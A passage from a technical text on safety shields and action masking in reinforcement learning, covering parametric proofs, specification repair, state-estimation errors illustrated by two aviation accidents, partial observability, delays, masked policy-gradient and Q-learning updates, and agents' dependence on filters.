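A finite list of models can't cover every brake strength. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the list with a single proof that contains unknown quantities. The agent measures these while it runs, and the shield inserts the current limits into a formula that is already proved.

Their example is a train that must stop before a certain point. The driver commands an acceleration u, but the train's actual acceleration is θu + φ, where θ and φ are unknown. If full braking commands a deceleration of B, the train can count only on

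(lower limit on θ) × B − (upper limit on φ)

and from speed v it stops within v² divided by twice that amount. Take a train at 30 metres a second with B equal to 1. If θ is at least 0.8 and φ at most 0.1, the guaranteed braking is 0.7 and the train needs 643 metres. If measurements raise the first limit to 0.95 and lower the second to 0.02, it needs 484. The shield can then let the train run at speed for another 159 metres.

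The unknown can also be a function, such as the slope of the track. The designer supplies a limit on how quickly the slope changes, so a measurement at one place also bounds the slope further along, but less tightly. If the slope adds at most 0.1 to the train's acceleration at one point, and that contribution can change by at most 0.0005 per metre, it is at most 0.2 after 200 metres.

Measurements contain noise, so every new limit has a small chance of being wrong. The designer caps the total chance of error, for example at one in a million, and each update uses some of it. When too little remains, the software skips the update and keeps the old limits. The agent also may not choose measurements by their values or reuse them at a later step. Without the first rule, it could measure something 20 times and keep the most favourable result, which would on average be off by almost two standard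 deviations.

The method covers far more possibilities than a list, but the designer still has to supply the form of the equation, the size of the noise and the limit on how fast the slope changes. The limits on fixed quantities such as θ can only get tighter. That is reasonable if θ is fixed, but if the brakes wear, the shield keeps using the strength they had when new, so a designer who expects wear has to include it in the model.

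### When an assumption stops holding

Statistical intervals have a similar weakness, because they assume that old and new trials come from the same environment. Suppose the drone has made 10,000 flights with a failure rate of 10%, giving an upper limit of 12%. The new tower raises the rate to 25%. After another 100 flights with 25 failures, the combined rate is 10.1% and the upper limit is still 12%, so the shield keeps permitting the action.

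A simple precaution is to compare recent flights with the old failure rate. If the rate were still 10%, five or more failures in 20 flights would occur only 4% of the time, and 25 or more in 100 would be extremely unlikely. The designer could also calculate the interval from the last 100 flights alone, but the margin would then be 16 percentage points, and the shield would block many acceptable actions even when nothing had changed.

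If the model rules out an event, a single observation of that event shows that the model is wrong. *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall et al., 2025) uses this to repair shields that software computes from logical rules. One of its examples is a mine pump that must run when the water is high, to prevent flooding, and must be off when there is methane, to prevent an explosion. The specification assumes that high water and methane never occur together.

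If they do, no action satisfies both rules and the shield's behaviour is undefined. A checker compares each step with the written assumptions. When one fails, the system pauses the agent and repairs the specification:

1. A learning program weakens the assumptions until they fit what happened.
2. Another program checks whether a controller could still satisfy all the rules.
3. If so, it computes a new shield.
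4. If not, the learning program weakens the rules as well, and the software computes a shield from the result.

In the mine, the first step allows methane and high water together. The pump would then have to be both on and off, so a rule must be relaxed. Logic doesn't determine whether a flood is better than the risk of an explosion. If the designer hasn't ranked the rules in advance, a person should approve the repair before the pump restarts.

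Georgescu and colleagues also tried the method on the Atari game Seaquest. They report that agents with the repaired shields kept near-optimal returns and complied perfectly with the logical specification. Perfect compliance is a weaker result when the software is allowed to relax the specification, so any such figure should come with a log of the repairs. The repairs are readable because they change written rules rather than numbers in a table.

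The checker also flags the problem only once methane and high water are both present, and pausing the agent then doesn't stop the water from rising. The system needs a safe fallback that doesn't rely on the assumption that has just failed.

### If the true model was never a candidate

Every method above chooses from a set of possible environments, which may be a list of models, a range of probabilities or an equation with unknown numbers. The proofs assume that the real environment is in the set. Suppose the set contains only full and half braking strength, but the car's brakes work at 40%. The car then needs 62.5 metres to stop. The mask lets it continue until only 50 metres remain, which is 12.5 metres too few even if it brakes as hard as it can.

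The first touch of the brakes may refute both models. In Fulton and Platzer's algorithm, an action passes if it is safe under every remaining model. If no model remains, every action meets that condition, so the algorithm, read literally, permits even acceleration. Their theorem doesn't cover this case because it assumes that the true model always remains. A programmer should add a check that switches to a fallback when the list of models is empty. The agent should also test the brakes early, since by 50 metres no fallback can stop the car in time.

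A wrong model is more dangerous when it fits all the evidence so far. Brakes that fade when hot may work at full strength in every gentle test. The software then discards the half-strength model, relaxes the mask and detects no problem until the first long descent. Keeping the half-strength model regardless of the evidence would limit the damage, but the mask would then have to allow for twice the stopping distance the car usually needs.

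## When the mask reads the wrong state

A shield with a perfect model still gives wrong answers if it looks up the wrong state. The state map τ has to work out the state from an observation o, such as a camera image or a set of sensor readings, so the mask in use is

m(τ(o), a)

when it should be m(s,a), where s is the true state. In TempestPy, as Pranger and Könighofer describe, the user writes τ as a Python function that picks out the features relevant to safety and rounds continuous values to fit the model. The safety calculation starts from the state this function returns, so it can't correct a mistake in the function.

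Suppose a drone needs 9 metres to stop, and its mask forbids flying on when a wall is closer than that. The rule is correct, but the state can be wrong for at least four reasons:

- A proxy may not track the condition the designer meant. Say the drone may stop its motors only on the ground, and the map takes zero height above the take-off point to mean "on the ground". Over a valley, the mask then permits stopping the motors in mid-air. After a landing on a hill, it forbids stopping them at all.
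- A sensor may be faulty. If the distance sensor is stuck at 20 metres, the mask lets the drone fly into the wall.
- The state may be out of date. At 10 metres a second, with a delay of 0.3 seconds between measuring and acting, a wall measured at 10 metres is only 7 metres away when the drone acts.
- The map may merge states that need different masks. If it rounds distances to the nearest 5 metres, 8 and 12 both become 10, and the mask permits flying on in both cases. Rounding down would remove this false allow, but 9.5 metres would become 5, which is a false block.

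Two aviation accidents show what such errors can do in in-service hard filters. In both, engineers had written the rules and human pilots were flying, with no learning agent involved. The accidents are therefore evidence about filters and the readings they depend on, but not about how a trained policy would behave.

### Warsaw, 1993: braking withheld on the runway

On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 ran off the end of a wet runway at Warsaw. The aircraft could slow down using ground spoilers (panels on the wings that reduce lift), thrust reversers and wheel brakes. Spoilers and reversers are dangerous in flight, so the software allowed them to deploy only when its sensors indicated that the aircraft was on the ground. The *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw, 1994) gives the conditions for deployment.

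| Device | Condition for use |
|---|---|
| Ground spoilers | shock absorbers compressed on both main landing gears (at least 6,300 kg on each), or wheel speed above 72 knots on both |
| Thrust reversers | shock absorbers compressed on both main landing gears |
| Wheel brakes, normal mode | wheel speed on both main landing gears above 80% of a reference speed set by the brake computer |

Other aircraft had reported sudden changes of wind, so the pilots approached about 20 knots faster than usual. They also banked right to counter a crosswind, although by then there was a strong tailwind. The right landing gear touched down at 15:33:48, 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway. The left gear registered contact nine seconds and 755 metres later. The software did not release the spoilers and reversers until then, and the wheel brakes took about another four seconds to start working. The tyres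 were probably sliding on water for much of this time.

The aircraft left the runway at 72 knots, hit an embankment 90 metres further on and caught fire. Of the 70 people on board, two died and 51 suffered serious injuries.

The sensors had worked, but the proxy was at fault. Weight on both landing gears is a good sign of a normal landing but a poor one when a fast aircraft comes down on one side. The block was also partly self-sustaining, because spoilers push an aircraft's weight onto its wheels, and these spoilers couldn't extend until the weight was there or the wheels were spinning.

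The Warsaw commission estimated that the aircraft would have needed about 310 metres beyond the end of the runway to stop. It had travelled more than twice that distance along the runway before the left gear touched down, so earlier braking might well have prevented the crash. The commission still named the crew's decisions as the cause, including their choice to continue the landing when they could have gone around. It said the aircraft's design and gaps in its manual had also influenced the crew's actions.

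The crew could not override the lock. The commission recommended that Airbus study an emergency control for the spoilers and reversers that would work whatever the ground sensors showed. Such a control removes the false block, but it also lets a pilot deploy the devices in the air by mistake.

### Qantas Flight 72, 2008: a false reading of the wing's angle

On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 with 315 people on board was flying from Singapore to Perth at 37,000 feet. Its flight-control computers guarded against a stall, in which the wings lose lift because the angle at which they meet the air, called the angle of attack, is too steep. If this angle was too high, the computers pushed the nose down, whatever the pilot was doing with the controls. In shielding terms, this was a post-shield with pitching down as its fallback.

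Three data units each supplied a value for the angle. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau investigated the accident, and ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011) explains how the computers combined these values:

1. Normally, they used the average of units 1 and 2, and limited how fast it could change.
2. If either unit differed too much from the median of the three, they kept using the last good average for 1.2 seconds.
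3. If a unit's value stayed wrong for more than a second, they rejected that unit for the rest of the flight.
4. When the 1.2 seconds ended, they used the current average of units 1 and 2 once, without comparing it with unit 3 or limiting the change.

A false spike lasting less than a second therefore started the 1.2-second hold but did not get the unit rejected. If the same unit was giving another false spike when the hold ended, the computers accepted the second one.

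Unit 1 began producing spikes at 04:40:26 UTC. At 04:42:27, two of them came 1.2 seconds apart. In response, one protection moved the elevators (the control surfaces on the tail) by 4° and another moved them by 6°. For about 1.8 seconds, the captain's controls had no effect. The nose dropped to 8.4° below horizontal, and the aircraft lost 690 feet before the captain could bring it back up. A weaker pitch-down followed at 04:45:08. Airbus reproduced the first pitch-down in simulations with readings of 50.6° from unit 1 and 2.3° from unit 2, which average about 26°.

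The movement threw people against the ceiling and injured at least 110 passengers and nine crew members, 12 of them seriously. At least 60 passengers had been sitting with their seat belts unfastened.

Given the true angle of about 2°, the protections would have done nothing. A larger error would have caused less harm, because an average above 30° would have switched off one of the two protections. A check that rejects only impossible values offers little defence against a false value that is still possible.

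Using the median of the three units would have filtered out the spikes, but Airbus had avoided the median because sensors 2 and 3 were close together on the right side of the aircraft. When the aircraft flew slightly sideways, both could be wrong in the same way, which would make the median wrong even though the other sensor was correct.

Airbus's redesign kept the average of units 1 and 2 but dropped the 1.2-second hold. It added checks that the three values were consistent and rejected a unit whose readings oscillated. Airbus also changed how the computers handled several other measurements.

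This was the only known accident of its kind in more than 28 million flight hours, so ordinary operation was unlikely to reveal the flaw. The ATSB concluded that engineers could probably have found it by systematically examining how the algorithm handled every type of input, especially when it switched modes. The designer of a state map can do the same by testing it with spikes, frozen values and missing readings at each mode switch.

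### Keeping every state that fits

When the observations don't settle which state the agent is in, the shield can keep a set B of all the states it might be in. After the agent takes action a and receives observation z, the new set is

B′ = all states s′ that can follow from some s in B under action a and can produce z

This needs a list of possible transitions and observations, but no probabilities. An action then has to be safe in every state in the set, which is why uncertainty costs the agent options. Suppose a drone in fog may be in one of three cells:

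| Cell | Actions that are safe there |
|---|---|
| A | north, east |
| B | east, south |
| C | south, west |

A drone that is certainly in A has two safe actions. If it might be in A or B, only east is safe in both cells. If it might be in any of the three cells, no action is safe in all of them, even though each cell has a safe action of its own. The shield therefore has to check sets of possible states for dead ends like this one, and forbid actions that could lead to them.

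*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) tested shields of this kind on six grid tasks. Over 5,000 episodes, an unshielded agent broke the safety requirement an average of 3,153 times per task during learning and 1,023 times afterwards. The shielded agent never broke it, but violations occurred when the team switched the shield off partway through training. Telling an unshielded agent which states were possible helped it learn but did not make it safe.

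An agent can sometimes regain blocked actions by gathering information. In one task, an agent that could see only nearby cells had to reach an exit without being caught by a faster robot. When the shield blocked moves to the south and east, the agent scanned the whole grid, which reduced the number of places where the robot might be. For this to work, the designer has to include an information-gathering action that is safe to use while the state is still unclear.

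In the same task, the shield hardly improved the agent's results. Like an absolute shield, it blocked actions with even a very small chance of causing a collision, and the unshielded agent rarely collided when it took those actions.

The guarantee depends on the true state staying in the set. If a sensor gives a reading that is impossible in that state under the model, the update removes the true state from the set. On the Qantas flight, a set-based filter that assumed unit 1 was always accurate would have discarded the true angle at the first spike. If the model allows for such readings, the set stays larger and the agent has fewer options. An empty set of states, like an empty list of candidate models, should trigger a fallback.

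These shields also take a lot of computation, since a grid with 64 cells has about 1.8 × 10^19 possible sets of cells. Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025), in *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, divide the model into parts, compute a shield for each and pass information about the possible states between them. A quarter of that grid has only 65,535 non-empty sets of its own cells, though each part must also include cells just over its border. They report that this method kept agents safe in environments a hundred times larger than other leading model-based methods could handle.

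### Planning for old information

If the maximum delay is known, a shield can work out which states the system could have reached since the last observation. The shield in *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues, 2023) starts from the last state it received and accounts for the actions the agent has taken since and every move the environment could have made. It permits a new action only if safety remains achievable in all the resulting states under the same delay.

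The tests used the driving simulator CARLA, with time steps of half a second. In the model, a pedestrian can move up to one metre per step, so after a delay of three steps the pedestrian may be three metres from the last observed position. The shield has to brake for the worst possible position, so it starts braking earlier as the delay grows. In the tests, it prevented every collision with another car at an intersection and every violation of the pedestrian rule.

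They measured the effect of delay in a simpler grid world, where a robot collected treasures while a child chased it at random. The figures are averages over 100 runs of 2,000 steps each.

| Delay in steps | Treasures collected | Times the shield intervened |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.5 | 90.9 |
| 1 | 34.3 | 107.5 |
| 2 | 31.5 | 114.1 |
| 3 | 26.8 | 122.0 |

With a delay of three steps, the robot collected 37% fewer treasures because the shield kept it further from the child's last known position. Setting the maximum delay too high reduces performance with no benefit, but if the real delay exceeds the maximum, the guarantee no longer holds.

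The pedestrian tests also exposed a problem with merged states. The model recorded the car's distance in steps of two metres and its speed in whole metres per second. Cano Córdoba and colleagues report that such rounding errors occasionally left the shield with no permitted action, even though they had deliberately made the model pessimistic about acceleration and braking. No violation followed, but a shield that always has a permitted action in its model can evidently have none when continuous motion is mapped to the model's states.

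### Allowing for mistakes in perception

A neural network that reads camera images can occasionally confuse almost any two states. A shield that keeps every possible state may then be unable to rule any out, and may block nearly every action. Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, therefore account for how likely each mistake is.

They first run the network on data with known states and count how often each state produces each output. Clopper–Pearson intervals around these rates allow for the limited amount of data. While the agent runs, the shield keeps a range of beliefs, where a belief b gives each state a probability. It starts from an ordinary mask m(s,a) for known states and permits action a if

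min over b of Σ b(s) · m(s,a) ≥ β

The left side is the lowest probability that the action is permitted in the true state, across all beliefs in the range. The designer chooses the required probability β.

In their worked example, there are two states, and the probability of state 1 is between 0.4 and 0.6. The network then gives an output that has a probability of 0.7 to 0.9 in state 1 and 0.2 to 0.4 in state 2. The lowest updated probability of state 1 comes from combining the least favourable values:

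0.4 × 0.7 / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) = 0.54

If an action is safe only in state 1, the shield blocks it when β is 0.6. Using the midpoint of each range would give 0.73, and the shield would permit the action. A shield that kept every possible state would block it at any β, because state 2 is still possible.

Scarbro and Mangal tested their shield and variants of it on four tasks, including one in which a taxiing aircraft uses a camera to follow the centre line of a runway. They report better safety than existing methods. The version with a guarantee was too slow for the largest models. A faster version, which samples beliefs instead of bounding them, handled larger models but lacks that guarantee.

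The error rates are separate for each true state, so they remain valid if a new policy visits some states more often than the old one did. They become invalid if the images change, for example because of snow.

The method also assumes that each output depends only on the current state, so a repeated output counts as new evidence. If the state in the example stays the same and the network gives the same output five times, the lowest probability of state 1 rises from 0.54 to 0.92, and the shield permits the action from the second output onwards. But if mud on the lens causes all five outputs, together they provide little more evidence than one. A damaged sensor tends to cause several mistakes in a row, as it did on the Qantas flight, so the shield needs a separate check for such faults before it counts repeated outputs as new evidence.

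## Training with a mask and what the policy does not learn

A mask with correct entries can still act like a wrong one if the training code applies it in some places but not others. Even if the code is right, a policy trained with a mask may learn very little about the actions the mask removes, which does no harm until someone switches the mask off.

### The masked update

Policy-gradient methods make actions more likely if they led to high returns and less likely if they did not. With a mask, training repeats these steps:

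1. The program overwrites the forbidden scores with a large negative number, and the agent samples an action from the resulting probabilities.
2. The program stores the state, the mask, the action, its probability and the reward.
3. After collecting a batch, the program recomputes the probabilities from the stored states and masks, and uses these masked probabilities to update the network.

The negative number that replaces a forbidden action's score must be very large in magnitude. Suppose 2 of 576 actions are valid, every score is 1.0, and the programmer uses −10. Each forbidden action then has a tiny probability, but there are 574 of them, so the agent picks one about once in 200 choices. If the programmer uses −100,000,000 instead, the agent never picks one.

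The update in step 3 changes each score in proportion to

G × (1 if the agent chose this action, otherwise 0, minus the action's probability)

where G is the return. Huang and Ontañón work this out for their four equal scores when the agent chooses the first action and earns a return of 1:

| | Action 1 (chosen) | Action 2 | Action 3 (invalid) | Action 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the mask | 0.67 | −0.33 | 0 | −0.33 |
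| Without the mask | 0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |

The zero appears because the program has replaced the third score with a constant, so changing the original score does not affect the probabilities. Huang and Ontañón prove that the masked row is the correct gradient for the policy the agent follows.

If the program samples with the mask but updates without it, it applies the bottom row's updates to actions sampled from a different policy. In this example every action earns 1, so there is nothing to learn. Averaged over the three permitted actions, the masked updates cancel out. The unmasked updates lower the third action's score by 0.25 and raise each of the others by 0.08, although the agent never tried the third action. If every return were −1, the unmasked updates would raise the third action's score instead.

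### The rule for Q-learning

Q-learning has no policy network. It estimates Q(s,a), the return the agent can expect after taking action a in state s, and usually picks the action with the highest estimate. The mask limits that choice, and it must also limit any random choices the agent makes to explore. It is easier to forget that the mask belongs in the learning target as well:

target = r + γ · max Q(s′,b), over actions b with m(s′,b) = 1

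Here r is the reward, s′ is the next state and γ is the discount on later rewards. Suppose r is 1, γ is 0.9, and the two permitted actions in the next state have estimates of 4 and 6. The network also gives a forbidden action an estimate of 10, which is a guess because the agent has never tried it. The correct target is 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4, but without the mask it is 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10.

An agent usually corrects an overestimate by trying the action and getting a lower return than it estimated. Here the mask prevents the agent from trying the action, so the estimate can stay at 10 and inflate the estimates for every state that leads to this one. The sign of this error is estimated returns that stay well above the returns the agent earns.

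### Coding errors and their signs

Many policy-gradient programs use Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which reuses each batch several times. PPO divides an action's current probability by the probability stored when the agent chose it, and limits the update once this ratio leaves a range such as 0.8 to 1.2. Before the first update on a batch, the network has not changed, so every ratio should be exactly 1. If the stored probability is masked and the recomputed one is not, the ratio in the four-action example is 0.25/0.33, or 0.75. For an untrained network with 2 valid actions among 576, the same mismatch gives a ratio of 0.0035.

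The same check can catch a program that fetches the mask too late. Suppose the drone flew north from an open cell and now has a wall to its north. If the program fetches the mask during the update, it gets the one for the current cell, and the recomputed probability of the stored action is zero. A late mask that permits the stored action is harder to detect, because the ratio is only slightly off. Some software starts a new episode as soon as the old one ends, so a mask fetched after the last step may belong to a different episode.

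Leaving the mask out of evaluation is an easy mistake because libraries often have separate code for masked evaluation. According to SB3 Contrib's *Maskable PPO*, the manual page for an open-source implementation, users must replace the standard evaluation functions with masked versions. Outside training, the program applies a mask only if the user passes one in. According to the same page, the library's tool for checking a new environment ignores the mask when it tries random actions, so an invalid action during that check does not mean the mask is broken.

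The page also describes an "invalid action mask" in which True marks the *valid* actions, so a programmer who relied on the name alone could reverse every entry. In the page's example, where 60 of 80 actions are invalid, a reversed mask would permit only the 60 invalid actions.

Sometimes the mask never reaches the policy. In April 2025, a user of Ray, another machine-learning library, posted a bug report titled *Official action mask PPO example can't work*. The log contains the error "Invalid action (51) sent to env!" followed by the mask's 100 entries. The entry for action 51 is zero, so the mask correctly ruled it out, but the agent chose it anyway. The log also contains repeated warnings that the user had set up a custom module without enabling the interface it needed, so the masking code may never have run, though the cause is unclear from the thread. The user noticed the problem only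 because this environment stops with an error when it receives an invalid action, whereas µRTS would have ignored the action and continued.

| Error | Sign in the logs |
|---|---|
| Sampling with the mask, updating without it | Ratios differ from 1 before the first update on a batch |
| Fetching the mask for a later state | Some stored actions have a recomputed probability of zero |
| Evaluating without the mask | Invalid actions appear in evaluation but not in training |
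| Masking every action | The mask adds up to zero, and all n actions have probability 1/n |
| Reversing the mask | Every action is invalid from the first step |
| Mask never reaches the policy | Invalid actions appear from the first step, about as often as in random play |

To detect these signs, the program has to log the mask and have the environment check each action independently of the mask. The µRTS experiments show that the average return alone is not enough.

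### Removing the mask in µRTS

Besides comparing masks with penalties, Huang and Ontañón tested two other strategies on the harvesting task in 2020. "Naive" masking samples actions with the mask but updates the policy without it. The other strategy uses the mask for both sampling and updates during training, then removes it for evaluation. Each game lasted up to 200 steps, and the figures are averages over four training runs.

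| Map | Return with mask | Return with mask removed | Orders to invalid units, mask removed | Return with naive masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 40.0 | 33.5 | 64 | 59.6 |
| 10×10 | 40.0 | 25.9 | 129 | 40.0 |
| 16×16 | 40.0 | 17.3 | 165 | 40.0 |
| 24×24 | 40.0 | 17.4 | 150 | 38.5 |

Huang and Ontañón conclude that the agents could still behave usefully without the mask. On every map but the smallest, these agents did far better than those trained with penalties.

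A likely reason for the decline on larger maps is that masked training only teaches the network to rank permitted actions against one another. Suppose training leaves the right unit's score 5 points above every other cell's. Without a mask, the agent would pick that unit 91% of the time among the 16 cells of the smallest map, but only 20% among the 576 cells of the largest. The number of cells can't be the whole explanation, since the two largest maps gave almost the same return.

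These agents wasted most of their orders but still earned some reward because µRTS discards invalid orders. Training had worked with an incomplete mask for the same reason.

Naive masking gave the highest return on the smallest map, where the agent learned to cross to the other side and harvest more resources there. Anyone watching only the return would have preferred the faulty code. The fault was visible in the policy, which changed much more between updates than with any other strategy, and in training on the largest map, which took 49% of the available steps to solve the task, compared with 18% for correct masking.

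A year later, in *Gym-μRTS*, Huang, Ontañón and colleagues (2021) repeated the comparison on the full game, in which the agent must also build an army and defeat an opponent. Training ran for 300 million steps instead of 500,000, and correct masking was clearly better. They point out that the code for the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a published benchmark, used the naive update.

An incomplete mask was also less useful in the full game, where masking only the type of order, such as "move" or "attack", made little difference. Masking the details too, such as the direction, improved results considerably. The program fetched these masks from the game after the agent had picked a unit, since the valid directions depend on which unit is moving.

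### Safer without a shield

The same question matters more for a safety shield. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) trained agents on a two-player version of Snake, using Q-learning with a neural network. The shield blocked turns that were too likely to end in a collision. In one experiment, the rewards encouraged a risky style in which the agent wins by cutting off the other snake. The penalty for losing was 100 points, and two of the shields also penalized the agent 100 points for every action they blocked.

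| Training | Wins in 1,000 games, no shield | Wins in 1,000 games, with shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Shield blocking risks above 1% | 698 | 906 |
| Same shield, blocked actions cost 100 | 776 | 919 |
| Shield blocking risks above 50%, blocked actions cost 100 | 741 | 925 |

During training, all the shielded agents earned more reward than the unshielded one. With the shield off, the agent that had trained without it won the most games, and it also had the fewest collisions in regular tests during training. With the shield on, the four agents were almost equal.

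The agent with the plain shield had no reason to avoid blocked actions, because it never experienced their consequences. More surprisingly, the 100-point penalty did not close the gap. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that the penalty applies to actions that might cause a collision some moves later, and that this danger is harder to learn than that of an immediate crash. The size of the penalty may also have mattered. A turn with a 2% risk of collision drew the same penalty as a certain loss, so the agent could not learn which blocked turns were the most dangerous.

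Training without a shield doesn't make an agent safe either. In a grid world where the agent can slip into lava, Pranger and Könighofer found that an unshielded agent reached a reasonable reward but kept breaking the safety rule throughout training.

### How a correction hides the mistake

A post-shield creates a related problem when it replaces an unsafe action with the nearest safe one. If the speed limit is 10 metres a second, the shield changes a proposal of either 11 or 50 to 10. Both proposals earn the same reward, so the agent has no reason to prefer the smaller mistake. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call this action aliasing in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*. A common remedy is a penalty proportional to the correction, which would be 40 times as large for 50 as for 11. Earlier studies they cite found that agents often did better with proportional penalties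 than with constant ones or none.

Chance partly determines whether an agent comes to depend on its filter. In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) trained 880 agents, with ten random starting points for each setting, and tested them with the filter on and off. The agents had to balance a pendulum or dock a spacecraft slowly enough to avoid a crash. The table covers the PPO agents whose filter simulated the next moves and handed control to a backup program if those moves looked unsafe.

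| Task | Penalty when the filter stepped in | Success with filter | Success without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | no | 100% | 100% |
| Pendulum | yes | 100% | 100% |
| Docking in two dimensions | no | 92% | 34% |
| Docking in two dimensions | yes | 73% | 46% |
| Docking in three dimensions | no | 50% | 44% |
| Docking in three dimensions | yes | 89% | 92% |

Hamilton and colleagues found that agents sometimes become dependent on the filter. Even within a single setting, some did and others did not, depending on the random start, so one trained agent that behaves well without its filter is weak evidence that the next one will. The penalty made dependence less likely but didn't prevent it. In the docking tasks, the penalty was only 0.001 per step, compared with a reward of 1 for docking, and they did not test other sizes.

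In all of these experiments, agents that trained without a filter and were penalized for actual violations were consistently among the best when tested without a filter. Training this way is an option only where violations do no harm, as in a simulator.

### Fading the shield out

An agent can also start with a shield and learn to do without it. In the grid tasks described earlier, Carr and colleagues trained agents behind a shield for 1,000 episodes, then either switched it off at once or faded it out by gradually lowering the probability of applying it from 1 to 0. During the fade, the agent made a few unsafe choices and learned from the penalties, while the shield still blocked most of the others. The table shows the average number of violations per task.

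| Shield | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| Never used | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Switched off at once | 1,867 | 502 |
| Faded out | 27 | 5 |
| Kept on | 0 | 0 |

Fading out the shield kept most of its benefit. Even the agents that lost the shield suddenly ended up safer than those that never had one, which is the opposite of the Snake result. One difference is that Carr and colleagues let their agents keep learning after the shield was removed. The Snake agents played without the shield only in tests, so they could not learn from their collisions. The grid tasks also gave rewards so rarely that many unshielded agents never learned to reach the goal, and the shield helped by keeping the agent alive long enough to find it.

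Fading still led to 27 violations on average. That may be acceptable in a simulator or where the shield blocks safe actions, but not where each violation destroys a drone.

### Teaching the policy what the filter would do

*Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin, November 2026) presents a method that avoids those violations in teams of robots that have to cross a shared space. The filter makes the smallest changes to the robots' proposed movements that prevent collisions. A practical reason for removing it is that it needs the position and plan of every robot and, with 20 robots, takes 16.9 milliseconds per step, compared with 0.6 milliseconds for each robot's own policy.

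They point out that the filter makes unsafe proposals look better than they are during training, because it corrects them before they do damage. They also note that the robots never come close to colliding, so the training data contain no examples of how to recover from a near-collision.

To address the first problem, the policy learns only from the actions the robots carried out, not from the ones they proposed. To address the second, the program generates states in which robots are about to collide, computes the filter's action in each, and trains the policy to imitate it. This step, called distillation, doesn't require any robot to move. The table shows the share of test episodes with a collision after the team removed the filter. The team trained all the policies with three robots.

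| Training behind the filter | 3 robots | 16 robots |
|---|---|---|
| Standard method (soft actor-critic), learning from proposals | 98.3% | 100% |
| Learning from executed actions | 8.0% | 100% |
| Standard method plus distillation | 0% | 13% |
| Executed actions plus distillation | 0% | 7% |
| Distillation alone | 0% | 2% |

The robots in the top row still reached all their goals, so a log of completed tasks would have looked perfect. Distillation produced most of the safety improvement. Adding reward-based learning to distillation made the larger teams less safe, but more of their robots reached their goals. With 16 robots, 99.6% did, compared with 92.6% for distillation alone.

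Gadipudi and colleagues also prove, for robots with simple dynamics, that a small imitation error keeps the probability of a collision low. The proof requires the invented states to cover the situations the robots will meet, and a crowd of 16 produces situations well beyond those possible with three robots. Each zero in the table comes from 300 episodes, so the true collision rate could be as high as 1% at 95% confidence. In 17 of 18 test flights with real miniature drones, every drone reached its goal without contact.

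### If the filter stays on

Many systems have no reason to remove the filter. An agent may come to depend on it, but *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) treats this as no problem if the filter also runs in use. For these systems, training without the filter can be a mistake. In tests of a learned safety filter, *FAITH* (2026) reports lower returns when the filter was added only after training, because the policy had not adapted to its corrections. The Snake agents hardly showed this effect. The agent given the shield only after training had 913 wins, and the one trained with the same shield had 906.

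A policy's dependence on its mask still matters if the mask can fail. Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026) observe in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* that a policy trained with a mask has not learned to tell which actions are valid. The policy therefore provides no backup when a stuck sensor makes the mask permit a collision. A designer can measure this dependence in a simulator by switching the mask off and counting the violations, using several separately trained agents because dependence varies so much between them.

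## Learning the mask from data

A simulator can look up which actions are valid, but a warehouse robot usually can't. In other systems, the valid actions can be computed, but doing so takes too long. Reboul and colleagues mention civil engineering, where each action refines a building's design, and checking the new design against the project's constraints may take extensive simulation. In both situations, a designer can train a model to predict the mask from examples. The designer then needs to know how often the learned mask is wrong, for which actions, and with what consequences.

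Training the agent without a mask and letting it discover which actions are useless has a hidden drawback for actions that are rarely valid.

### How unmasked training suppresses valid actions

Zabounidis and colleagues studied this drawback mainly in Craftax, a survival game with 43 actions, of which only five to eight are valid in a typical state. The action "descend" takes the player to the next floor. It is valid only when the player is on a ladder and has killed eight monsters on the current floor. Otherwise it does nothing.

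Early in training, an agent without a mask tries "descend" in many places where the action wastes a turn, and each update lowers the action's score a little. The network uses the same parameters for every state, so the score also falls in states the agent has not reached yet, including those where it would be standing on a ladder. By the time the agent reaches a ladder, it almost never picks "descend".

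The paper proves a limit on the action's probability. Let s* be an unvisited state in which action a is valid, and let n be the number of actions. After T updates,

π(a|s*) ≤ exp(−K) / n

where K is the total amount by which the updates have lowered the action's score in s*. Each update adds

κ = η · φ(s*)ᵀ E[ π(a|s) · |A(s,a)| · φ(s) ]

Here η is the learning rate and φ(s) is the list of features the network computes for state s. A(s,a), the advantage, is how much better or worse action a is than the policy's average in s. The expectation E runs over the states the agent visits. The bound holds under these conditions:

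- Action a is invalid in every state visited so far.
- In those states, an invalid action is always worth less than the best valid one.
- The features of s* are similar enough to those of the visited states that κ is positive at every update.
- Each score is a weighted sum of fixed features, and all actions start with equal scores.

The proof uses the fact that each update's changes to the scores in s* add up to zero across all actions. If the score of a falls, other scores must rise, so the softmax denominator never drops below its starting value. With 43 actions, "descend" starts at a probability of 0.023. Once K reaches 5.5, the upper limit on its probability is below 0.0001.

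The paper's abstract describes the decline as exponential in the number of updates, which is a stronger claim than the bound supports. The bound is exponential in K, and κ contains the action's probability in the visited states, so each further update adds less to the decline as the agent stops trying the action there.

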